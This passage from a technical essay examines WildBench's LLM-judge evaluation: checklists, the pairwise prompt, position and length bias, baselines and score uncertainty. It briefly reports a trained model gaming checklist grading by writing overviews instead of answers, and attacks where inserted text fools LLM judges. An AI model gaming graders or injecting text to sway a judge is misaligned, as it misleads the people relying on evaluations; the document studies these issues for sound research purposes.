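The weakest judges gained the most. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues gave small judges an analysis written by GPT-4o and had them do only the grading. Qwen2-1.5B's agreement with GPT-4o's grades rose from 36 to 70 percent. Some of that increase is inevitable when a judge reads GPT-4o's opinion first, but Qwen2-1.5B's agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose, from 36 to 58 percent. Small judges apparently have more trouble producing an analysis than turning one into a grade, and a checklist provides part of the analysis. WildBench's judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had less to gain from the checklists because it had helped write them.

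### Lists by models and lists by people

In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better a judge does with a checklist that people wrote. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that would be hard to judge, each with one answer that people had preferred. In many pairs, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or had better formatting or a more confident tone. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no questions for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge picked the answer that people preferred, where guessing would give 50.

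| Judge | No list | List by the judge itself | List by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The models' own checklists helped every judge, most only a little but DeepSeek's a lot. Checklists written by people helped far more, and having the models write more checklists or revise them repeatedly did not close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that rubrics people wrote for individual queries helped judges more than coarser rubrics or none. Model-written rubrics still fell short, although they improved when the model could first read rubrics for similar queries.

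The size of the gap in *RubricBench* probably doesn't carry over to WildBench. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges, which is why some judges without a list did worse than chance. They also tested the human lists on spare answers to check that the lists separated good from bad, but they didn't test the models' lists this way. Two models wrote WildBench's lists and human reviewers then checked them, a combination that *RubricBench* does not test.

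Still, the models' lists sometimes missed problems in the request itself. One user wanted Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human list required an answer to say so and to define which cases it covered. The model's list required specific software libraries the user had never mentioned, and was written as if handling every case were possible. With that list, the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted code that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. People wanted the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's list rewarded correct arithmetic using a made-up one.

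Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item. Five methods of generating lists recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human items, and between 54 and 76 percent of the generated items matched nothing on the human list. They call the unmatched items hallucinations, which seems too harsh. When Furuhashi and colleagues compared generated lists with InFoBench's human ones, they found that items unique to the models often covered sensible points the question had left unstated, and that more than half of all items appeared in both sets. InFoBench's instructions tend to state their demands explicitly, such as a letter of about 250 words, and models are good at turning those into questions. *RubricBench* deliberately includes requests with unstated demands, such as a walking tour for elderly people, which needs places to rest.

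The G20 request looks more like those in InFoBench, because the user spelled out nearly everything. Many WildBench tasks are less explicit. Experts could write or check the criteria for these, as ExpertLongBench did for long professional documents. A lawyer can say what a summary of a court case must contain because the profession has standards for it. It is less obvious who the expert would be for a stranger's poetic essay, and WildBench would have needed experts for a thousand unrelated tasks.

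### Whether the judge can make up for a bad list

A model writes the checklist by guessing what the user wanted, so it may leave out something important. To allow for this, both of WildBench's judge prompts present the checklist as a guide and add, "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". The judge may therefore still consider what the list omits.

Letting the judge look beyond the checklist helps more when the list omits something than when it contains a mistake. The prompt has no instruction to ignore a question that shouldn't be there, and a few lines later the judge is told to give its assessment "according to the checklist". The SQL checklist contains a mistake of this kind, so the judge would have to overrule it.

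GPT-4-Turbo is also the judge, so it may overlook when grading whatever it overlooked when writing the checklist questions. But when grading it can see an answer, which can reveal what the checklist missed. If a task leaves out an interest rate, for example, a response that asks for the rate makes the omission obvious, even if the model didn't notice it when writing the checklist.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of that one sentence. The best available evidence comes from *RubricBench*, where all seven judges in the main comparison did better with their own flawed lists than with none, on pairs chosen to fool them. The good questions on those lists apparently helped more than the bad ones hurt. So WildBench's checklists are probably worth having, and the second premise, that they state what a good answer needs, holds fairly well for demands the user stated. But a model may well get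 less credit than it deserves when it rightly asks a question or says that the task can't be done.

### Checklists as a training signal

A flawed list matters more when developers train a model to satisfy it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes such training on 130,000 instructions from WildChat. For each instruction, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. A model with 72 billion parameters then listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes/no requirements with weights from 0 to 100.

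The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The large model graded each answer 25 times on each requirement, and the researchers averaged the grades. When a program could check a requirement, such as the number of commas, they had the large model write that program and averaged the program's result with the grades. This handles the counting that WildBench leaves to its judge. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one requirement, and trained the small model to favor the better answer in each pair.

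The trained model improved on all five benchmarks in the study. For example, its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench and from 51.3 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard. Training on grades that the same large model gave without a checklist produced scores of 76.1 and 51.0, so the checklists made a difference. A reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, worked better on AlpacaEval. Training with it raised the win rate from 33.5 to 44.8 percent, compared with 36.2 for checklists, but lowered the results on two tests of precise instruction-following.

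In early experiments, the model also sometimes exploited the checklist by producing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview touches on every item. The researchers then added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight: the response must address the request directly, without excess or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone. WildBench's judge can mark down an empty overview, but no item on the printed part of the G20 checklist requires it to.

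How the large model wrote the lists also mattered. When it saw only the instruction, the resulting model did about as well on InFoBench but worse on the other two tests of instruction-following, and on one of those it ended slightly below where it had started. Lin and colleagues don't mention showing any answers to the models that wrote WildBench's checklists. A list based on particular answers can end up tailored to them, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept answers away from their annotators. But without examples of bad answers, it is harder to anticipate what can go wrong.

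WildBench's published leaderboards stop before this study appeared, so they can't show how such training affects a WildBench score. A model trained on WildChat requests with checklists much like WildBench's would probably do well. It might have learned to address everything a user asks for, as the researchers believe, or only to look complete to a judge with a checklist. The researchers did not test their model on WildBench, and a higher score there would not show which of these it had learned.

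## The pairwise judge prompt

Lin and colleagues wrote one prompt template for the pairwise judge. A program fills it in with the conversation, the two answers and the checklist. The rest of the wording is the same for every task, so a flaw in it could affect every pairwise verdict in WildBench.

### What the judge reads

The template opens with the judge's role, "expert evaluator", and its task of evaluating the responses of two AI models. Without this opening, a language model that receives a user's request might simply answer it. The judge must then read the query and the conversation history before evaluating the responses. The instruction to work "based on and rules provided below" is missing words, presumably "the checklist", but the error is probably harmless.

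The prompt has separate slots for the conversation history and the current query, which is the message both answers respond to. In the spreadsheet task, the history includes the failed formula and the user's complaint, so the judge can detect if an answer offers the same formula again.

The two answers follow as Response A and Response B. The prompt doesn't name the models that wrote them, which should keep the judge from favoring a well-known model. Markers at the beginning and end of each slot separate the texts, which is useful because answers often contain their own headings, code or quoted messages. But the markers can't stop an answer from including text meant to influence the judge. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes earlier attacks in which text inserted into a passage fooled LLM judges rating the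 passage's relevance.

The prompt places the checklist after both answers, along with a sentence that allows the judge to consider factors not on the list. Language models process text from start to end, so the judge processes both answers before the checklist. It can still refer back to the answers while it writes. Lin and colleagues report no test of whether putting the checklist first would change any verdicts.

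### The five verdicts

After the checklist come the rules, which give the judge five verdicts to choose from:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A++ | Response A is much better |
| A+ | Response A is only slightly better |
| A=B | The responses are of the same quality |
| B+ | Response B is only slightly better |
| B++ | Response B is much better |

The prompt instructs the judge to use A=B, a tie, "sparingly". Ties do little to separate models, and a cautious judge might otherwise choose one whenever a comparison was difficult. But the instruction also pushes the judge to pick a winner between answers it can barely tell apart, and something irrelevant, such as which answer came first, could then decide the verdict.

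WildBench doesn't define "much" or "slightly", so each judge has to decide how big a difference counts as "much". If a G20 essay falls 60 words short, one judge might call it slightly worse and another much worse. This choice affects the score because a big win earns twice as many points as a slight one, and WildBench's length rule cancels only slight wins.

### Analysis before the verdict

The last part of the template sets the format of the reply. The judge must answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, and fill in six fields in this order:

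1. An analysis of Response A
2. An analysis of Response B
3. Where the two perform equally well
4. Where A is better than B
5. Where B is better than A
6. The choice of verdict

Only the choice affects the score. The other fields come first because a language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A fault that the judge finds while analyzing Response A can therefore change its choice. If the choice came first, the analysis could not affect it.

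Lin and colleagues modeled this on human evaluation, where judges often have to give detailed feedback before they decide. They also compare it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. People can also read the written reasons to check a verdict they doubt. But the reasons don't guarantee a sound verdict. In the *RubricBench* cases described earlier, judges correctly noted that an answer had failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway.

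It is also unclear whether writing an analysis makes verdicts more accurate. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 ways of prompting a judge, with 25 open models as judges. It used four datasets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer, and averaged the results over both orders of the answers. The judges agreed with people on 66.2 percent of pairs when asked only for the winner in a simple prompt, and on 65.6 percent when they had to explain themselves first. Counting only the best judge on each dataset, agreement was slightly higher with explanations, at 85.2 percent compared with 84.8.

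Liu and colleagues also tested WildBench's pairwise prompt. Across the 25 open models, it scored 64.0 percent, about two points below the simple prompt. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with people.

| Dataset | Simple prompt | WildBench's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| MT-Bench | 79.8 | 84.0 |
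| InstruSum | 81.3 | 73.7 |
| Average | 85.7 | 82.2 |

These averages probably make WildBench's prompt look worse than it is. The simple prompt comes from the same researchers as the two LLMBar datasets and includes rules against common biases, so it may have an advantage on those datasets. WildBench's prompt did better on MT-Bench, whose open-ended conversations are probably the closest of the four to WildBench's own tasks. The datasets also lack WildBench's checklists, so the comparison doesn't measure what the checklists add. Still, WildBench's prompt did clearly worse on InstruSum, where users set specific requirements for a summary, and WildBench's own tasks also contain many specific requirements.

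The fixed order of the fields could introduce a small bias. The judge always writes the case for Response B immediately before choosing a verdict, and A++ always comes first in the list of verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric appears can bias a judge. Judging every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, would largely cancel any bias toward either label.

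### What the prompt leaves out

The rules require the judge to write down the checklist it used, but the JSON form has no field for the checklist or for answers to its questions. So a developer whose model scores badly can't simply count how often it missed a word limit or ignored part of a request.

The prompt also includes no reference solution and doesn't require the judge to write one. In *WildVision* (2024), a benchmark for models that interpret images, the judge, GPT-4o, must first write its own answer, then compare both assistants' answers with it and correct any mistakes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, writing a reference answer first raised judges' average agreement with people from 66.2 to 67.1 percent. With the best judge on each dataset, agreement rose from 84.8 to 86.9 percent. The benefit is probably greatest in mathematics and coding, where a worked solution can expose an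 error, and smaller for tasks such as the G20 essay.

*WildVision*'s judge also has an instruction that asking for clarification is more helpful than guessing when a request is ambiguous. WildBench's prompt lacks this instruction, which might have helped with the problem from the previous section, where an answer can lose credit for rightly asking the user a question.

Finally, the judge has no tools for running code or looking up facts.

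### One comparison, step by step

One WildBench task asks for Python code that goes through a folder and its subfolders and deletes images that are not horizontal. Suppose two models answer it. Response A is a bare script that visits every subfolder, reads each image's width and height, closes the file, and deletes it if the image is taller than it is wide. Response B works the same way, but explains each step and warns the user to make a backup. It also has a bug, because it tries to delete each vertical image while the file is still open. This would work on a Mac, but Windows normally blocks it, so the script would stop with an error at the first vertical image.

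In its analysis of Response A, the judge might write that the script is correct but comes with no explanation and no warning about deleting files permanently. It might praise Response B for including both. Both scripts check the subfolders and compare width with height, so the judge lists these points under equal performance. It then notes that A is shorter and that B is safer and easier for a beginner to follow, and chooses B+.

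This is a reasonable verdict from a judge that overlooked the open file. A judge that noticed it might choose A+, or A++ if it assumed the user had Windows. Running both scripts on a Windows computer would reveal the bug, but WildBench's judge has only the text, and nobody knows whether the user had Windows.

Both scripts also keep square images, although a square image isn't horizontal either. Because the two answers share this fault, it gives the judge no reason to prefer one over the other. A pairwise verdict shows only which answer is better, so two bad answers can get the same verdict as two good ones.

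### When the order of the answers matters

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers measure it by having the judge compare the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. In the Python example, a judge that prefers the script with the backup warning would choose B+ first and A+ after the swap. If it chose B+ both times, it would be favoring whichever script came second.

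Judges tested in 2025 and 2026 still often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to name a winner, they picked the same position both times on between 24 percent (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for Qwen3-4B and 76 percent for Llama-3-8B. Most of these judges are smaller or cheaper than the best models of late 2026, which may be more consistent. WildBench's five verdicts also allow milder inconsistencies, such as a tie in one order and a slight win in the other.

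The favored position depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the summary comparisons in which the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908, and it picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, and it picked the second in both orders in 68 and the first in 38.

The preferred position can also depend on the test. GPT-4o-mini leaned strongly toward the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The labels may matter too, and WildBench uses "Response A" and "Response B." *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61 percent of the time. Replacing the labels with neutral ones, such as arbitrary ID numbers, reduced the bias by four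 to seven percentage points.

Order matters most when the answers are close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges, found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between answers and little on the length of the texts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), for example, one of two clearly unequal models won overall in all ten repetitions, whichever position its answers had. But some individual verdicts changed between repetitions even when the order stayed the same and the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the judge's replies. Some verdicts that change after a swap would therefore have changed anyway, so the percentages above probably overstate the effect of order alone.

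A change after a swap is still a useful warning that a verdict is unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known correct verdicts. On pairs where the judge changed its choice after a swap, its original verdict was right 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. On pairs where it kept its choice, the original verdict was right 60 to 69 percent of the time, so even consistent verdicts were wrong about a third of the time.

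Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it much more accurate. Liu and colleagues tested a method in which the judge compares the responses in both orders, then resolves any disagreement between its two verdicts. Its consistency rose from 46.0 to 86.5, where 100 means perfect agreement between the two orders, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.2 to 66.8 percent.

Lin and colleagues do not say, in the paper or on the front page of the WildBench repository, whether the tested model's answer always appears in the same position, is placed at random, or is judged in both positions. The cost suggests that the judge sees each pair only once, since they put WB-Reward at three to four times the price of WB-Score, which needs one judge call per task. With three baselines, WB-Reward needs three calls per task if the judge sees the answers in one order and six if it sees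 them in both, and each call includes two answers instead of one.

If the judge sees each pair only once, whether the order is fixed or random matters a great deal. Suppose that on 30 percent of the tasks the judge calls the second answer slightly better, whichever answer that is. Judging both orders would give an average score of zero on those tasks. If the tested model's answer always came second, the model would gain 50 points on each of them, adding 15 points (0.3 × 50) to its average against that baseline. Other models would get a similar boost, so the ranking would change less than the scores, but a model could appear to beat a baseline that is really its equal.

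With a random order, the model would gain 50 points on about half of those tasks and lose 50 on the rest. Over 1,024 tasks, the typical error would be 50 × √0.3 / √1,024, or a little under one point. Random order is good enough for a benchmark average, though it can't correct individual verdicts. Judging both orders can reduce position bias somewhat more than random order does. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this for the stronger judges when the researchers recorded preferences on a continuous scale.

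### Copies and variants of the template

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) copied the template almost word for word, including the garbled phrase in the opening instructions, but replaced the checklist with a summary of what each user wanted. The researchers searched WildChat for conversations in which users had reacted to an answer, for example by complaining or asking for a revision. GPT-4o then summarized these users' preferences, such as concise and direct answers. WildBench's models had to infer what users wanted from the request, without seeing their reactions to an answer.

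Shi and colleagues used the prompt to compare two versions of Llama 3, one trained on their data and the other on UltraFeedback, an existing training set. Without the users' preferences in the prompt, GPT-4o chose their version in 45.5 percent of comparisons and the UltraFeedback version in 38.8 percent. With the preferences in the checklist slot, their version won 50.8 percent. This shows that the slot's contents can change verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that the new verdicts were better, because the winning model's training data had taught it to satisfy preferences of the same kind. In a separate check, GPT-4o with the preferences agreed with human annotators 57 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 63 percent.

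They also adapted the template to choose the best of five answers when building training data. The judge could name one answer as much better than the rest or call all five equal. Leaving out a verdict for a slight preference makes sense when picking one answer to train on, but it would make the template less useful for measuring how far apart two models are.

To compute WB-Elo ratings, WildBench converts single-answer grades into "virtual" comparisons instead of running the pairwise prompt on every pair of models (see *WB-Elo Computation*).

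## From verdicts to the WB-Reward

WildBench converts the judge's five verdicts into 100, 50, 0, −50 or −100 points, and the WB-Reward averages these over the tasks and then over the three baselines. If r(i, b) is the number of points a model earns on task i against baseline b, then

R(b) = [r(1, b) + r(2, b) + … + r(1024, b)] / 1,024

WB-Reward = [R(GPT-4-Turbo) + R(Claude 3 Haiku) + R(Llama-2-70B-chat)] / 3

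In the main results of Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o earns 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3 points against the three baselines, so its WB-Reward is (1.5 + 46.3 + 59.3) / 3, or 35.7. The judge found it about level with GPT-4-Turbo, the baseline against which it earned 1.5. A baseline scores zero against itself, so GPT-4-Turbo's WB-Reward is (0 + 45.3 + 58.4) / 3, or 34.6. This baseline is listed as version 0429 in the paper's text but as 0409 in the results table, which matches the version OpenAI released on April 9, 2024.

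Very different models can end up with the same average. A model that is slightly better than a baseline on 60 percent of tasks and ties on the rest scores 30. A model that is much better on 65 percent and much worse on 35 percent also scores 30, though most people would be wary of a model that fails badly on a third of their requests. Win and loss counts would distinguish the two, but the main results table omits them. Lin and colleagues also give no reason for counting a big win as exactly two slight ones.

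### How the baseline changes the ranking

The ranking of Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B depends on the baseline. Opus leads 34.3 to 31.9 when the baseline is Haiku, but Llama-3-70B leads 50.2 to 46.3 when it is Llama-2-70B. Llama-3-70B also has the higher combined score, 21.0 to 20.1, although Opus ranks higher on both WB-Score and Chatbot Arena.

Those gaps are small, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Chance is a less convincing explanation for some other differences in the same results. The table shows the first model's lead in points for each pair.

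| Pair | Against GPT-4-Turbo | Against Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama-3-70B | −1.4 | 2.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama-3-8B-SimPO | 2.1 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o over Llama-3-70B | 20.5 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama-2-7B over Gemma-2B | 16.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 |

The last two rows are easy to explain. Llama-2-70B is so much weaker than GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B that the judge will often call both "much better". Each then earns 100 points, regardless of the difference between them. Comparing two weak models with GPT-4-Turbo creates the same problem, because GPT-4-Turbo beats both soundly.

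Opus and the small SimPO model differ by 15 points when Haiku is the baseline but barely differ with the other two baselines, which is harder to explain. A developer who used only Llama-2-70B as a baseline would conclude that the two models were equally good.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Comparing every model with a baseline works best if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose three models write the G20 essay. Essay A is long enough but plain, essay B is poetic but has little data, and essay C is full of data but under 1,200 words. A judge could reasonably prefer B to A for its style, A to C for its length, and C to B for its data. These preferences are non-transitive, so they don't produce a ranking.

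Average pairwise results can form a cycle even if the judge is consistent on every task. Suppose the judge ranks three models A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. So when changing the baseline reverses the order of two models, the models may simply have different strengths.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often preferences were non-transitive on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. This happened on 4.0 percent of instructions for three models of clearly different ability and 8.5 percent for three closely matched models. Most of these cases involved near-ties, and the figures fell to 0.3 and 2.9 percent when the researchers counted even the faintest preference as a win. When near-ties counted as ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker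 judge, gave non-transitive preferences on more than 20 percent of instructions for both sets of models.

The researchers then compared 20 models with one another, judging each pair in both orders. On average, no three models formed a cycle in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. But the win rates weren't quite consistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72 percent of the time.

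Small mismatches like this changed the rankings. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. This is a strict measure, since swapping places with a neighbor even once changes a model's rank. Across pairs of baselines, an average of 61 percent of models kept their rank.

WildBench's style of prompt may make non-transitive verdicts more common. The same researchers tried six prompts on the three closely matched models. A bare comparison produced 68 non-transitive cases, and adding a checklist reduced them to 64. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised the number to 153. WildBench combines reasoning, a checklist and permission to declare a tie, and that combination produced 193 cases, or about a quarter of the instructions. The researchers did not test WildBench's own wording, and allowing ties creates more ways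 to be non-transitive (A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C). Even so, the result is a concern for WildBench because it relies on a few fixed baselines.

One remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. On AlpacaEval, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, both corrected for length. Because comparing every pair takes many comparisons, the researchers also designed a smaller tournament that matches a new model with opponents near its own level, and it did nearly as well. *ELSPR* (2025) instead tries to fix the judge by removing non-transitive preferences from its training data.

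### Whether three baselines are enough

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested WildBench's choice of three baselines on 21 models that also had Chatbot Arena ratings, using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The table gives τ for all pairs and for pairs whose scores are close.

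| Score | All pairs | Pairs less than 5 points apart | Pairs less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, three baselines | 0.900 | 0.579 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4-Turbo only | 0.852 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
| Haiku only | 0.890 | 0.368 | 0.000 |
| Llama-2-70B only | 0.852 | 0.091 | −0.429 |

Three baselines clearly did better than one, especially for models with similar scores. But the last column is based on very few pairs. In the scores Xu and colleagues list, only 11 pairs have WB-Rewards less than two points apart, and the order matches Arena's for eight of them. Coin tosses would match Arena's order for at least eight of the 11 about one time in nine.

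Some of the improvement probably comes from collecting three times as many verdicts. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several baselines, none of the mixtures consistently beat a single baseline. So if the number of comparisons is fixed, three baselines may not be better than one good one.

Mid-ranked models seem to make good baselines. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the baseline for a newer version of Arena-Hard with 750 tasks. They compared each resulting ranking with one from a full round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the τ between the two rankings was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. On about 500 of the 750 tasks, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons didn't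 help rank the other models. Using more baselines improved the ranking, but by less than replacing o3 with a randomly chosen model.

WildBench's own results fit this pattern. Scores against Haiku alone, the middle baseline, correlated with Arena's ratings about as well as scores against all three baselines (0.974 versus 0.973). Using three baselines therefore reduces the problem without eliminating it, and the main advantage may be protection against choosing a bad one.

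### How much of a gap is chance

A WB-Reward also depends on which 1,024 tasks are in the benchmark. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically change if Lin and colleagues drew another set of similar tasks. It equals s / √n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the points vary from task to task.

Since the points run from −100 to 100, the standard deviation s is at most 100, which it reaches only if half the verdicts are "much better" and half are "much worse". The standard error is then at most 100 / √1,024, or 3.1 points. The same limit applies to the average over three baselines. A more typical model might be much better than a baseline on 25 percent of tasks, slightly better on 30 percent, tied on 10 percent, slightly worse on 25 percent and much worse on 10 percent. Its score would be 17.5, with a standard deviation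 of 68 and a standard error of 2.1.

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so this model's score would be 17.5 plus or minus 4. The gap between two such models is affected by the errors in both scores, and would have a standard error of about 3 points if those errors were unrelated. The standard error is probably smaller, because both models attempt the same tasks against the same baseline answers. As a rule of thumb, a gap needs to be about four to six points before chance becomes a poor explanation.

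Lin and colleagues publish no intervals, either in the paper or on the front page of the code repository. Several of their gaps are well below this threshold. GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo by 1.1 points, Llama-3-70B leads Claude 3 Opus by 0.9, and Llama-2-70B leads Qwen1.5-7B by 0.2. The models in each pair are effectively tied. The 20-point gap between Llama-3-70B and Command-R-Plus is far too large to be due to chance. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) shows how to derive intervals in this kind of evaluation, for both model quality and judge reliability.

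Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked how many tasks a benchmark needs. A task helps to rank two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. If the better model gets the higher verdict on 55 percent of those tasks, a simple test needs 617 of them to detect this advantage four times out of five. With their most informative baseline, the average pair of models got different verdicts on 61 percent of tasks, so the benchmark would need about 1,012 tasks. With o3 as the baseline, it would need 1,372. WildBench's 1,024 tasks are barely enough to detect such a small advantage with one very informative baseline, though its three verdicts per task should help.

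The WildBench results also contain a small repeat test, because each baseline was also a tested model. A perfectly consistent judge would give equal and opposite scores when two models swapped roles. GPT-4-Turbo scored 45.3 against Haiku, and Haiku scored −46.9 against GPT-4-Turbo. The other two pairs of scores are 58.4 and −56.9, and 21.4 and −23.6. The scores in each pair differ in size by only about two points.

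This eases the concern about the order of the answers, which Lin and colleagues don't explain. If the tested model's answer always appeared in a favored position, each model in a pair would gain when it was the one being tested. A 15-point bonus, as in the earlier example, would make each pair of scores add up to 30. They add up to −1.6, 1.5 and −2.2, so there is no sign of a large bonus. But these three models are fairly far apart in quality, and position matters most when answers are close.

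The third premise, that verdicts and averages preserve the differences between answers, therefore holds for large gaps between 2024 models but not for gaps of a point or two. Developers often hope to detect improvements of that size.

### The length rule

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. To counter this, WildBench can turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. The table shows the points for the tested model when K is 500.

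| Verdict on the tested model's answer | Its length compared with the baseline's | Points before the rule | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 600 characters longer | 50 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 400 characters longer | 50 | 50 |
| Slightly better | 600 characters shorter | 50 | 50 |
| Much better | 600 characters longer | 100 | 100 |
| Slightly worse | 600 characters shorter | −50 | 0 |

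Six hundred characters is about 100 words. The rule is easy to understand, and visitors to the leaderboard could set K themselves, choosing a lower value if they preferred short answers. The paper's main results use K = infinity, which turns the rule off.

The rule treats padding and useful length alike. Suppose one G20 essay has 1,260 words and another has 1,150, and the judge rates the longer one slightly better because it meets the user's minimum of 1,200. The difference is roughly 650 characters, so the rule cancels a deserved win. The rule also fails to correct the worst cases of bias. If an answer's length leads the judge to rate it "much better", the answer keeps all 100 points.

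Lin and colleagues tried values of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and infinity, and call 500 the best because it gave the highest correlation with human judgments. Their table gives correlations only for 500 and infinity, and these hardly differ. Changing from infinity to 500 raises the correlation with Arena ratings over 14 models from 0.973 to 0.976, leaves it at 0.984 over the top six, and lowers the rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.974. With so few models, these differences are too small to justify preferring one setting over the other.

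The rule may affect the scores more than the order. Xu and colleagues took their WB-Rewards from data that WildBench had released, and 16 of their models also appear in the WildBench paper's table of scores computed without the rule. For 14 of the 16, the released score is closer to zero. GPT-4o, for example, falls from 35.7 to 32.5, and Llama-2-7B rises from −48.0 to −43.6. The released scores may include the rule, since turning wins and losses into ties pulls averages toward zero, but this is a guess because Xu and colleagues don't mention a value of K.

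### Testing whether length still matters

Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench is robust to length bias. Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-3-70B write answers of nearly the same length, 2,965 and 2,983 characters on average, yet they rank 33rd and 5th of 40. Yi-1.5-6B writes the fourth-longest answers but ranks 29th.

These examples show that length isn't the only thing that counts, but they can't rule out that it has an effect. Two basketball players of the same height can differ enormously in skill, and height is still an advantage. A proper test would compare answers of equal quality and different length.

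The published figures allow a rough version of that test if Arena ratings stand in for quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo has a rating of 1105 and writes unusually short answers, averaging 1,844 characters on the September 2024 leaderboard. Tulu-2-70B, DBRX, Starling-7B and Mixtral-8x7B have similar ratings (1099 to 1114) but write longer answers, with averages between 2,576 and 2,908 characters. Their WB-Rewards range from −25.4 to −11.9, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's is −33.5. Gemma-7B, which also writes short answers, has a higher Arena rating than Llama-2-7B (1047 compared with 1012) but a lower WB-Reward (−57 compared with −48).

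Both cases suggest that WildBench penalizes short answers more than Arena's voters do. But there are only two, and these models might be worse at WildBench's tasks for other reasons. Still, these cases come closer to testing the effect of length than a comparison of two models whose answers are equally long.

Hu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, that length affects judges through the amount of information in an answer. This makes the effect hard to remove, because some of it is legitimate. A user who asks for travel advice, for example, may be glad of three more suggestions. Reward models can also learn to favor length or style over quality, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*.

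### Other ways to correct for length

AlpacaEval corrects for length with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past verdicts. The formula predicts the chance of a win based on which models are competing, how much their answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. AlpacaEval then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the win rate the formula predicts.

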